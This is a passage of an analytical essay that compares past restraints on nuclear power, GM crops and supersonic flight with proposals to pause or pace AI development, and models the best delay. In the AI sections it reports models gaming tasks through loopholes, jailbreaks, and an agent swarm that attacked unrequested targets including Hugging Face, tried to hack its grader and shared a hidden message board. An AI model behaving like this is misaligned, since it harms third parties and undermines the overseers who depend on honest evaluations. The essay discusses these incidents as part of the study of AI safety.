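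The main objection is that Germany might have built fewer wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019), a defence of the German policy, calls it "revisionist history" to assume that Germany would have built as many. Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of this objection. After deciding on the phase-out, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%, or about 30 TWh more a year. If the phase-out caused that whole increase, its cost falls from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. At the same saving per TWh, the phase-out would have had to cause about 200 TWh of extra renewable output to pay for itself. Germany's entire increase between 2010 and 2017 was only about 110 TWh, so extra renewables could offset some of the cost but probably not all of it.

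The phase-out may have prevented accidents. Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the reactors would otherwise have closed about ten years later, and put the total cost from 2011 to 2032 at $250 billion. The highest estimate they cite for the cost of the Fukushima disaster is $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even if Germany had otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of an accident that bad. With the later range of €3–8 billion a year, the chance would have to be roughly 10–25%.

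The actual risk was much lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident on the scale of Fukushima, or worse, every 60 to 150 years. Germany had about 4% of the world's reactors. If they were as dangerous as the average, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was:

1 − 0.5^(0.04 × 21 / 60) ≈ 1%

If we use 150 years instead of 60, it is 0.4%. People may reasonably accept a loss larger than the expected loss from a disaster to avoid it, but here they would have accepted one at least ten times as large, most of it other people's lives.

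Campaigners on both sides of the German argument use larger and less careful numbers. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, blames the phase-out for 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24,000 early deaths by March 2026. Later closures explain some of the gap between these figures and the estimate by Jarvis and colleagues, but the carbon figure still averages 63 million tonnes a year. Jan Emblemsvåg, an engineering professor, asked what would have happened if Germany had invested in reactors instead of renewables. Fraunhofer ISI's *Critical response to the scientific article* objects that he counted some of the money twice, because he added what the owners of wind and solar plants had spent to the subsidies that helped them recover it.

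### Deaths that reactors prevented

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen made a simpler estimate for the whole world in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013). They assumed that without reactors, every country would have produced the same electricity from fossil fuels, about 95% of it from coal. They multiplied each year's nuclear output by the deaths that coal and gas cause per terawatt-hour, then subtracted the deaths caused by nuclear power. By this method, reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. From 2000 to 2009, they prevented an average of 76,000 a year, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000.

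The range reflects uncertainty about how deadly coal is (7 to 114 deaths per terawatt-hour, with a central value of 29). It leaves out uncertainty about which fuel would have replaced nuclear power, and that matters just as much. With the central values, the number of deaths prevented by each terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity is:

| Fuel that nuclear power replaced | Deaths prevented per TWh |
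|---|---|
| 95% coal, 5% gas | 27 |
| Half coal, half gas | 16 |
| Gas only | 3 |

As a check, dividing the German study's 1,100 deaths by 53 TWh gives 21 deaths per TWh, which is plausible for a country that replaced its reactors mostly with coal.

Sovacool, Parenteau and colleagues (2013) replied in *Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* that energy efficiency and renewables could cut emissions faster than reactors. They also argued that nuclear power saves lives only at high cost and with a greater risk of spreading nuclear weapons, and that Kharecha and Hansen had miscalculated the cancer risk from radiation. Kharecha and Hansen answered in *Response to Comment on “Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions”* that wind and solar power cannot simply replace plants that run day and night.

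The argument about renewables is stronger for the future than for 1971 to 2009, because renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity even in the last decade of that period. The dispute over cancer has little effect on the result. Kharecha and Hansen attributed 4,900 deaths to nuclear power, and if the true number were ten times higher, their total of deaths prevented would fall by only about 2%. They left out the risk of spreading nuclear weapons because nobody can put a sensible number on it, and that omission is more serious.

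Kharecha and Hansen measured the benefit of reactors that utilities built. To estimate the harm done by restraint, one has to guess how many more they would have built without it. If better rules had led American utilities to finish 30 of the 124 reactors they cancelled, those reactors would have prevented about 6,500 deaths a year by replacing coal, but only about 650 by replacing gas. This assumes that each had a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and ran 90% of the time. The number 30 is invented, and the death rates come from Europe, but the example shows why the harm from the American stall probably fell over time, because gas has replaced much of the coal that reactors would have displaced in the 1980s.

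### Japan without its reactors

In Japan, a large part of the harm came from saving electricity. After the Fukushima disaster, the government asked people to use less power, with targets that varied by region and over time. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared death rates under stricter and looser targets. More people died under the stricter ones, especially on very hot days, mainly because they used less air conditioning. EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, puts the toll at 7,710 early deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among the elderly.

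He and Tanaka compare what happened with a Japan that had no savings campaign, not with one that kept its reactors running. The government could perhaps have asked factories and offices to save more, or told old people to keep their air conditioning on. Some of the deaths therefore resulted from how it managed the shortage. Higher electricity prices after the shutdown also led Japanese households to use less electricity and caused more deaths in very cold weather, according to a 2019 study by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi cited by Jarvis and colleagues.

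In *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, Kharecha and Sato (2019) found that emissions in the two countries rose less than early news reports suggested, because renewable output reached record levels and energy use stayed flat or fell. But they calculated that both countries could have avoided many deaths by cutting coal and gas instead of nuclear power. Japan had a better reason than Germany to shut its reactors in 2011, because a tsunami had just wrecked one of its plants and nobody had yet checked whether the others could survive one.

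### The crops Europe did not grow

The Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops* describes how Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated how much lower emissions would have been if European farmers had grown transgenic crops as widely as American farmers did in 2017. For five crops, including maize, soya and rapeseed, they assumed that insect resistance raises yields by 9.7% and herbicide tolerance by 6.5%. They reasoned that if Europe harvested more from the same fields, farmers elsewhere would clear less land. They estimated a saving of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, almost two-thirds of it from maize. This is equivalent to 7.5% of the EU's farm emissions and close to the extra emissions that Jarvis and colleagues attribute to the German nuclear phase-out.

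Kovak and colleagues assumed that each extra tonne grown in Europe means one tonne less grown elsewhere, and they accept that this probably overstates the benefit. Cheaper grain, for example, encourages people to feed more of it to animals. They also left out the effect of Europe's example, which has discouraged other countries from growing these crops. They think this omission understates the benefit by more than their assumption overstates it. They may be right, but they did not measure the effect.

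Inf'OGM, criticising a similar calculation, disputes its yield gains of 13–14%, which came partly from a 2014 review by Klümper and Qaim. The US National Academies also found in 2016 that American yields had not clearly grown faster since farmers adopted transgenic crops. Kovak and colleagues used lower gains, but their result still depends on them. If yields rose half as much as they assumed, and each extra tonne grown in Europe displaced only half a tonne elsewhere, the saving would fall to about 8 million tonnes.

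The economist Casper Hansen and a colleague used national data instead of field trials. They estimate that without transgenic crops, the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce as much as it did in 2019, and that bans have held the global gain to a third of its potential. These estimates support the view that the crops raise yields, but the finding that poor countries would benefit most from lifting their bans weakens the case that Europe lost a great deal.

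All these estimates concern transgenic crops, which the EU still restricts. The delay to gene-edited crops has probably cost much less so far, because few varieties have been ready to sell anywhere since the 2018 court ruling. The cost would have grown each year as developers finished more varieties.

### Supersonic aircraft and the ozone layer

Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, before scientists had worked out the most serious environmental objection to it. That August, Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of 500 such aircraft might destroy up to half of the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Researchers for the US Department of Transportation studied the problem for the next three years and concluded that a few dozen Concordes would do little damage, but that a fleet of hundreds would need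 cleaner engines.

The predictions then changed several times. In the late 1970s chemists measured some of the reactions more accurately, and for a while their models predicted that supersonic aircraft would barely affect ozone or might even increase it. Later work again predicted a loss, though a much smaller one than Johnston's worst case. In 1999 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that supersonic airliners would warm the climate about five times as much as the ordinary airliners they replaced, mainly because of the water vapour they leave in the stratosphere. More recent modelling suggests that aircraft cruising at 20 kilometres do far more harm to ozone than those at 15. Boom Supersonic's Overture would cruise at about 18 kilometres.

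The American ban does not deserve credit for preventing all this damage. The models assume hundreds of aircraft, but airlines flew only 14 Concordes, though they were free to fly more over the ocean. If high costs would have kept the fleet small anyway, the ban did little to protect the ozone layer. In that case it also deprived travellers of little, at least until somebody could have built a cheaper aircraft. Its clearest benefit was sparing Americans the noise of sonic booms.

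### What people did with the time

A technology can improve during a restraint without improving because of it. One test is whether anyone would have paid for the work if the technology had been freely allowed:

| Case | Work the restraint prompted | Progress that came anyway | What people lost or failed to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic flight | Research on softer booms | Better computer models and weather forecasts | How people react to softer booms; experience of building airliners |
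| American reactors | Some safety improvements | More output from existing plants | Construction skills |
| German reactors | Perhaps some extra renewables | Cheaper wind and solar power | Working reactors and their staff |
| Japanese reactors | Protection against tsunamis and power failures | Cheaper solar power | More than 20 reactors |
| European crops | Research on the safety of GMOs | CRISPR | Experience in European fields |

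The softer sonic boom is the best example of an improvement that restraint helped to cause. Airlines would have had little reason to pay for a quieter boom if governments had allowed the noise, because their passengers don't hear it. But the ban took away the market for a quiet aircraft and left the work to public agencies. About thirty years passed between the main theory and its first flight test, and NASA did not order the X-59 until 2018. Most of the 53 years since the ban therefore brought little progress, and more money would probably have helped more than more time.

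The ozone dispute had an unplanned benefit. When chemists warned in 1974 that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, they could draw on measurements and models from the supersonic research programme. This benefit came more from the dispute than from the FAA's ban on supersonic flight over land, which was a response to noise.

The researchers who developed CRISPR gene editing were studying how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, and European GMO law had nothing to do with their work. Because the EU had been cautious, European farmers had not already committed themselves to the older technique when this more precise one appeared. But nobody had planned the delay with that in mind, and a government that restrains a technology can't count on similar luck.

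Europe also learned from countries that did not wait. American farmers lost some of their early savings in pesticides as weeds became resistant to the herbicides, according to *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate* in Choices. European governments learned this without having the resistant weeds themselves. They could do this only because their restraint was regional, since a worldwide ban would have left nobody to learn from. But slow and expensive approval in many countries kept most developers to two traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, so farmers everywhere learned less about traits such as drought tolerance.

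American reactors became more reliable while the industry lost the skills to build new ones. Safety rules and closer cooperation between owners after the Three Mile Island accident probably helped, because a well-maintained reactor breaks down less often. But owners in competitive markets also had a financial reason to improve, since they lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. It is hard to say how much of the improvement depended on the restraint, but none of it required companies to stop building new plants.

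Germany used its time worst. The phase-out set closing dates for reactors rather than conditions for staying open, so their owners had no reason to make them safer for the long term. Germany still has no permanent store for its nuclear waste, though the waste was one of the main objections to the reactors. Solar and wind power became cheaper during these years, with help from German subsidies, but Germany could have paid those subsidies and closed coal plants before reactors.

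### Where waiting paid off

Delay seems to have helped most where somebody said what was wrong with a technology and somebody else paid to fix it. The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research is the clearest example, because the scientists named a specific danger and agreed on precautions within months. In Japan, a new regulator told owners what their reactors would have to withstand, and the owners who wanted to restart them paid for sea walls and backup power. That made the reactors safer, though people also died in the heat while the reactors were shut. The X-59 is a weaker example, because NASA began its main test so late and the proposed American rule doesn't yet permit the soft thump the aircraft was built to make.

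Some cases went badly even though opponents had stated their objection and research was well funded. The EU spent more than €300 million on 130 research projects over 25 years, which led to the conclusion that GM crops are no riskier than conventionally bred ones, according to *Genetically engineered crops for sustainably enhanced food production systems*. European governments still kept their restrictions on transgenic crops. Some voters objected to large seed companies or to moving genes between species, and safety trials could not have resolved those objections.

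California's moratorium on new reactors is a harder case because it rested on a practical objection, the lack of a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste, and the law said what would end the moratorium. The federal government then spent about $15 billion on a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but abandoned it around 2010 after years of opposition from the state. Fifty years after California set its condition, nobody has met it. Engineers made a good deal of progress on how to bury the waste, but no state was willing to take it.

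For a delay to settle an objection, the objection has to be clear and answerable by evidence, the research has to be funded, and somebody has to have both the authority and the will to accept the answer. The scientists who halted recombinant DNA research had the authority, and they had the will because they wanted to go back to their experiments. Japan's regulator could approve a reactor, but local governments and courts could still keep it closed, which is partly why so few reactors have restarted.

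Even where a delay did some good, the useful work could take much less time than the delay itself. Japan's new safety rules came into force in July 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted about two years later, but others have still not restarted.

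## What extra time could do for AI safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that proposals for a pause have always faced the question of what to do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers use it to advance alignment.

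### Empty time and used time

A delay is wasted if nobody works on the problem that justified it. Most of the 53 years since the United States banned supersonic flight over land were wasted in this way. By contrast, the scientists who halted recombinant DNA research in 1974 used the seven-month pause to agree on precautions.

An AI pause could easily pass without much safety research getting done. The companies that would have to stop also employ many of the alignment researchers and own the models and chips those researchers need. If a pause cut off the companies' income, they might dismiss safety staff along with everyone else. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, adds in a 2026 essay that if AI systems are to do alignment research during a pause, they must be left enough computing power for it.

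The length of a delay is a poor measure of its value because the amount of safety work done in that time can vary widely. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. During a one-year pause, those 100 would do 100 researcher-years of safety work before the next model arrived. If the other 900 also switched to safety, the company would do 1,000 researcher-years, as much as its safety team now does in ten years. In a LessWrong forum debate under the post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, one participant similarly defined a one-year pause as devoting a year's worth of resources to safety.

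### When safety work is too slow

Carlsmith says people need three abilities to develop advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to make each new level of AI safe. Risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous the next step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back, or steer it elsewhere, when safety requires it.

He argues for restraint because safety work takes time, and if developers have too little time at some stage, the next systems they build could destroy humanity. He thinks many opponents of restraint never confront this risk. If they accept that such cases are realistic and still refuse to slow down, he writes, "our plan is to die" in those cases.

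Whether AI could solve the problem by doing the safety research itself depends on what else it speeds up. Suppose each new generation of models needs a year of safety work, and a company builds a new generation every six months. In two years it builds four generations and makes two of them safe. If AI makes both model building and safety work three times as fast, the company builds four generations in eight months and still makes only two of them safe. To catch up, it has to speed up safety work more than model building, or wait longer between generations.

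Restraint also depends on risk evaluation, because somebody has to know when to slow down. Carlsmith mainly wants companies and governments to be able to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears, which he calls "building the brakes". He pictures a series of checks instead of one long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and somebody would have the authority to let them proceed once they did. Japan's regulator treated reactors much the same way after Fukushima, whereas Germany set closing dates that applied regardless of safety improvements.

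This argument supports restraint only if safety work is too slow and extra time would help. Carlsmith thinks both conditions are likely enough to justify serious effort, but he warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because other dangers continue during the wait.

### Alignment research

Most advocates of delay would spend the time mainly on alignment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes failures that developers had not been able to fix. Users could trick models into breaking their own rules (known as jailbreaking), and models exploited loopholes to score well on tasks they had not done. A method that reduced these failures, and kept them low in new tests and larger models, would be progress.

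Scher and colleagues, who like Soares and Yudkowsky work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would want much more before lifting a halt. Their possible conditions include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligent AI. The first condition alone rules out a short pause, even if someone quickly finds the right method.

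Estimates of the time needed vary widely. Amodei's estimate of an extra year or two is the most hopeful. Eli Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), says that making the risk very small would take many years. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough.

One reason for the disagreement is that adding researchers cannot speed up some kinds of research. The LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose six years of a 30-year programme are serial. If ten times as many researchers shared the other 24 years of work, the programme would take 6 + 24/10 = 8.4 years, and adding even more people could never bring it below six. AI researchers that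 think faster than people might shorten the serial part too, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

The post's author thinks that even a 15% chance of needing such a long pause would make Anthropic's approach look reckless. The participant who defined a one-year pause put the chance at about 5% and replied that even 50% would not change the strategy much, because cutting the risk of disaster from 40% to 20% is a better goal than getting it below 5%. They disagree partly about what a delay is for, since a year or two may be very valuable for halving the risk even if it is almost useless for making sure that disaster is avoided.

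Soares and Yudkowsky would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence before trying to solve alignment, because they doubt that people are intelligent enough to solve it now. Carlsmith expects any method that works on biological brains to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human minds into computers might eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people are working directly on that.

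### Testing by outsiders

Amodei wants every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. Progress would mean that outsiders could confirm for themselves that safeguards work as the company describes.

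Recent experience suggests that AI companies need help. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills.

Giving evaluators access does not require a long delay. Anthropic committed to it in September 2026, and two months later Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators. Knowing what their findings imply is harder. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to take a dangerous step until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards, as governments already require for aircraft. Lifland also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models,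 but he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is so poor. None of the three estimates how long it would take to make that science reliable.

### Fixing software before the attackers arrive

In Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

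Defenders can use the same AI abilities as attackers to find software flaws first, but engineers must also write a fix and get people to install it before attackers have a model that can exploit the flaw. Suppose hospitals need nine months to install a fix, and criminals will have such a model in six. Delaying the criminals' model by three months would then be enough, and a longer delay would add little protection against that flaw. A pause in training new models would not stop attackers who already have a capable one.

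Scher and colleagues think it may eventually be possible to protect all critical computer systems, but they expect a period when AI can attack these systems and defenders have not finished securing them. They don't say how long that period would last. They also doubt that this approach works for every danger, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be far cheaper to carry out than to defend against.

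### Laws, agreements and public consent

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move slowly compared with AI. He writes that AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. The EU took almost eight years to go from the court ruling on gene-edited plants to a new law.

Under a domestic law, progress could mean a regulator with the power to block a dangerous model and enough expertise to use that power well. An international agreement would also need a way for rival governments to check on each other. Under MIRI's draft, they would locate the world's AI chips and verify whether anyone is using them to train new models. A delay would help only if people used it to develop and test the tools for these checks. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* defended a pause as a stopgap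 while governments build stronger international rules.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects that if alignment turns out to be hard, avoiding a catastrophe will often require a pause or a severe slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He wants outsiders to spend those months learning to measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power. Being able to measure these things would be useful even if the pause came later than he hopes.

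Extra time would also let the public make decisions about AI, which would matter even if alignment were easy. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI and needs time to deliberate. Scher and colleagues think political leaders would want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They cite a 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for superintelligence to be prohibited until there was a broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

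A government could measure public support with a vote, but would find it much harder to judge when the public had thought about AI for long enough. California set a practical condition for ending its moratorium on new reactors, and fifty years later nobody has met it. A condition that depends on consensus could go unmet for at least as long. Some supporters of a halt would accept that, but other people might understandably see the halt as a permanent ban.

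### From two weeks to decades

The shortest proposals aim to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which do the same in turn. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Anthropic will start with 14 days. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

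*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI employees, does not specify how long a delay should last. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They thought people might need "the option to buy time", which is close to Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes.

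| Proposal | Length | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days for each new frontier model | Using the model in research on more capable ones |
| Anthropic's postponed training | At least six weeks | The first stage of training its next model |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | The same as Anthropic's wait, but for every frontier company |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None given | Nothing until governments have the tools |
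| Lifland | Many years | AI research and development, ideally by agreement with China |
| MIRI | As long as necessary, potentially decades | Large training runs and research leading to superintelligence |

A waiting period can delay stronger AI by more or less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model but each small setback slows later work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. If the effect of the 60-day wait grew in proportion, a company would have to wait about six months with each model to gain even one of Amodei's extra years. Lifland estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only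 two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 85. Häggström wants to stop the car. His comparison is fair if the 14-day wait is judged only by the research time it adds, but a short wait also lets companies and regulators practise waiting and learn how to check compliance, and they can lengthen it later.

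*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. MIRI's proposed halt would also last until certain conditions were met, but its limits are unusually strict. It would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

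### Whether automated research turns time into safety

The best recent evidence that researchers could use a short delay well comes from AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked such systems to reduce ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The systems proposed training methods and data, which had to improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

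The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a test that the systems had not used during development, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, and starting the systems from human ideas did not improve their results. If companies can run many such systems at once, they could do a lot of this work in a few months.

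But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure, so the systems could test whether an idea had worked. Nobody has a similar test for whether a superintelligent AI would remain honest once it no longer needed people. For problems like that, researchers have to judge which proposals are promising before they can measure success.

The quality of that judgement matters more when AI systems produce many ideas. Suppose a laboratory compares eight proposals in a knockout contest, so the best one has to win three times. A judge who picks the better proposal in 80% of pairs would choose the best of the eight 51% of the time (0.8^3). One who is right in 60% of pairs would choose it 22% of the time, not much better than the 13% expected from a random choice. The laboratory could test all eight if that took little work, but some alignment ideas might take months of work to try.

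For now, automated research can probably shorten the work on failures that people already know how to measure. It may help less where people have to judge the proposed solutions themselves, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, as Carlsmith points out. Scher and colleagues also worry that the AI systems capable of solving the hardest problems may themselves be misaligned. Researchers would first need some way to get honest work from them, which more computing power would not provide.

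### Learning from stronger systems

The main argument against pausing early is that researchers learn about safety by building and studying more capable models. Amodei says that trying to solve alignment with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so researchers had few examples of the behaviour that worried them. People learned something from the swarm that attacked Hugging Face that they could hardly have learned from a 2023 chatbot.

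If this is right, researchers might learn all they can from existing models before a long pause ends. They would fix the failures they could see and then have to guess about stronger systems. This may be one reason to expect more from the first years of a pause than from later ones. Carlsmith also thinks the early years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the system developers build to study the danger may cause it. Engineers can learn from an ordinary product's failures and try again, but they would not get a second attempt if a superintelligent system took control. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is also awkward because people could repeat it about every generation of models, including the last one that was safe to study.

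Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into alignment, which implies that researchers have plenty to do before they need stronger ones. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested on larger models give this view some support, though a model 4.7 times larger may not behave like one that is far more capable. Researchers could learn more without training new models by developing a fix on a model from two or three years ago, applying it to each later generation that already exists, and seeing at what point it stops working.

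## Calculating how long to wait

How long it is worth delaying AI depends on how fast safety work reduces the danger and on what people lose while they wait. Simple algebra shows how the two trade off. The numbers in the first two examples are illustrations, not estimates.

### A model with three numbers

Let p be the chance that launching a superintelligent AI kills everyone. Safety work reduces p at a yearly rate s, so after t years it has shrunk by the factor e^(−st). Meanwhile a share m of the people alive today die each year, before the AI can bring them any benefit. The chance that someone alive today lives to see the launch and survives it is:

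(1 − p) × e^(−mt)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product keeps growing as long as:

s × p / (1 − p) > m

The left side is the yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch, as a proportion of that chance, and the right side is the share of people who die waiting. The two are equal when p has fallen to m/(m + s), which is the moment to launch. If the risk starts at P, and P is above that level, the best wait is:

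t = (1/s) × ln(P × (m + s) / m)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of everyone alive. With m at 0.8% and a starting risk of 20%, the results are:

| Rate of safety progress (s) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching the launch and surviving it |
|---|---|---|---|
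| 1% | None | 20% | 80.0% |
| 5% | 7.4 years | 13.8% | 81.2% |
| 10% | 9.9 years | 7.4% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 5.1 years | 1.6% | 94.5% |

(These are continuous rates, so an s of 50% cuts the risk by 39% over a full year.)

The wait is longest when progress cuts the risk by around 9% or 10% a year, and shorter when progress is much slower or faster. At 1%, a year of work lowers the risk only from 20% to 19.8%, while 0.8% of the people AI might have saved die. At 50%, the risk is below 2% after five years, so there is little left to remove.

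The last column matters more than the length of the wait. When s is 5%, waiting the ideal 7.4 years improves a person's chances by only 1.2 percentage points over launching immediately, so missing that date by several years would lose little. Raising s from 5% to 50% improves those chances by 13 points. On these numbers, speeding up safety work matters much more than choosing exactly the right date. Nobody knows the real value of s, and estimates of how long alignment will take range from a year or two to decades.

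### A less careful rival

Now suppose that each year there is a chance h that a less careful developer launches first, with a risk of q. Waiting then pays only if:

s × p > m × (1 − p) + h × (q − p)

The new term is the chance of being overtaken multiplied by the extra danger. With s = 5%, h = 5%, q = 40% and p still starting at 20%, a year of safety work gains 1 percentage point. Deaths during the wait subtract 0.64 points and the rival subtracts another 1, so waiting does more harm than good even at the start. The balance worsens later, because p falls and the gap between the two developers widens. With the other values unchanged, waiting makes sense only if h is below 1.8%. Faster safety work can still justify a wait, but with s at 50% the rival shortens the best wait from 5.1 years to 2.8.

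Under this rule, if two developers each believe that their own risk is 20% and the other's is 40%, both will calculate that they should launch at once, though at least one of them is wrong about the risks. An agreement that bound both would remove the last term and bring back the 7.4-year wait, so the size of h depends on whether a pause would hold.

### Bostrom's estimate for people alive today

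Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die of something. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

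If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when p is below 97%. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that this does not make a 97% risk acceptable, since the calculation leaves out so much. The limit also depends on how much longer people would live. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and no extra years to the rest, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%.

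He then lets people wait while safety improves. His formula is almost the same as the one above, but it also counts the years people live before the launch. These are some of the best waits he finds:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
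| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These waits are probably too short even on Bostrom's own view of whose interests count. He sets the yearly death rate at 2.5%, as if people were equally likely to die at every age. But 170,000 people die each day, which is only 0.8% of the world's population a year. That share will rise as the people alive today grow older, but over the next ten years 0.8% is much closer than 2.5% to the actual rate. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, using 0.8% in the small model lengthens the best wait from eight months to about ten years.

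The results also depend heavily on assumptions about what people value. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the centuries of extra life lose most of their value and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait drops back to zero. If, in addition, each extra year of life matters a little less than the one before, the wait rises to 4.4 years, and the launch would then have a 48% chance of killing everyone.

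That last figure shows that the "best" launch in these models can be extremely dangerous. If risk instead fell by 10% a year, with the other assumptions unchanged, people who started at a 50% risk would wait 8.4 years and launch when it had fallen to 21%.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different answer in his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, where he considered all the people who might ever live. Every year of delay in settling space means an enormous number of possible lives are never lived. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would use up less than 1% of the time available, while extinction would mean losing all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

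The two papers are consistent. The 2003 article also said that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, and the 2026 paper analyzes that case.

The small model can show the difference. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, m is no longer the share of people who die each year. It is the yearly chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before the launch. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that makes this kind of trade. If that chance is 0.1%, an invented figure, the best waits from a starting risk of 20% are:

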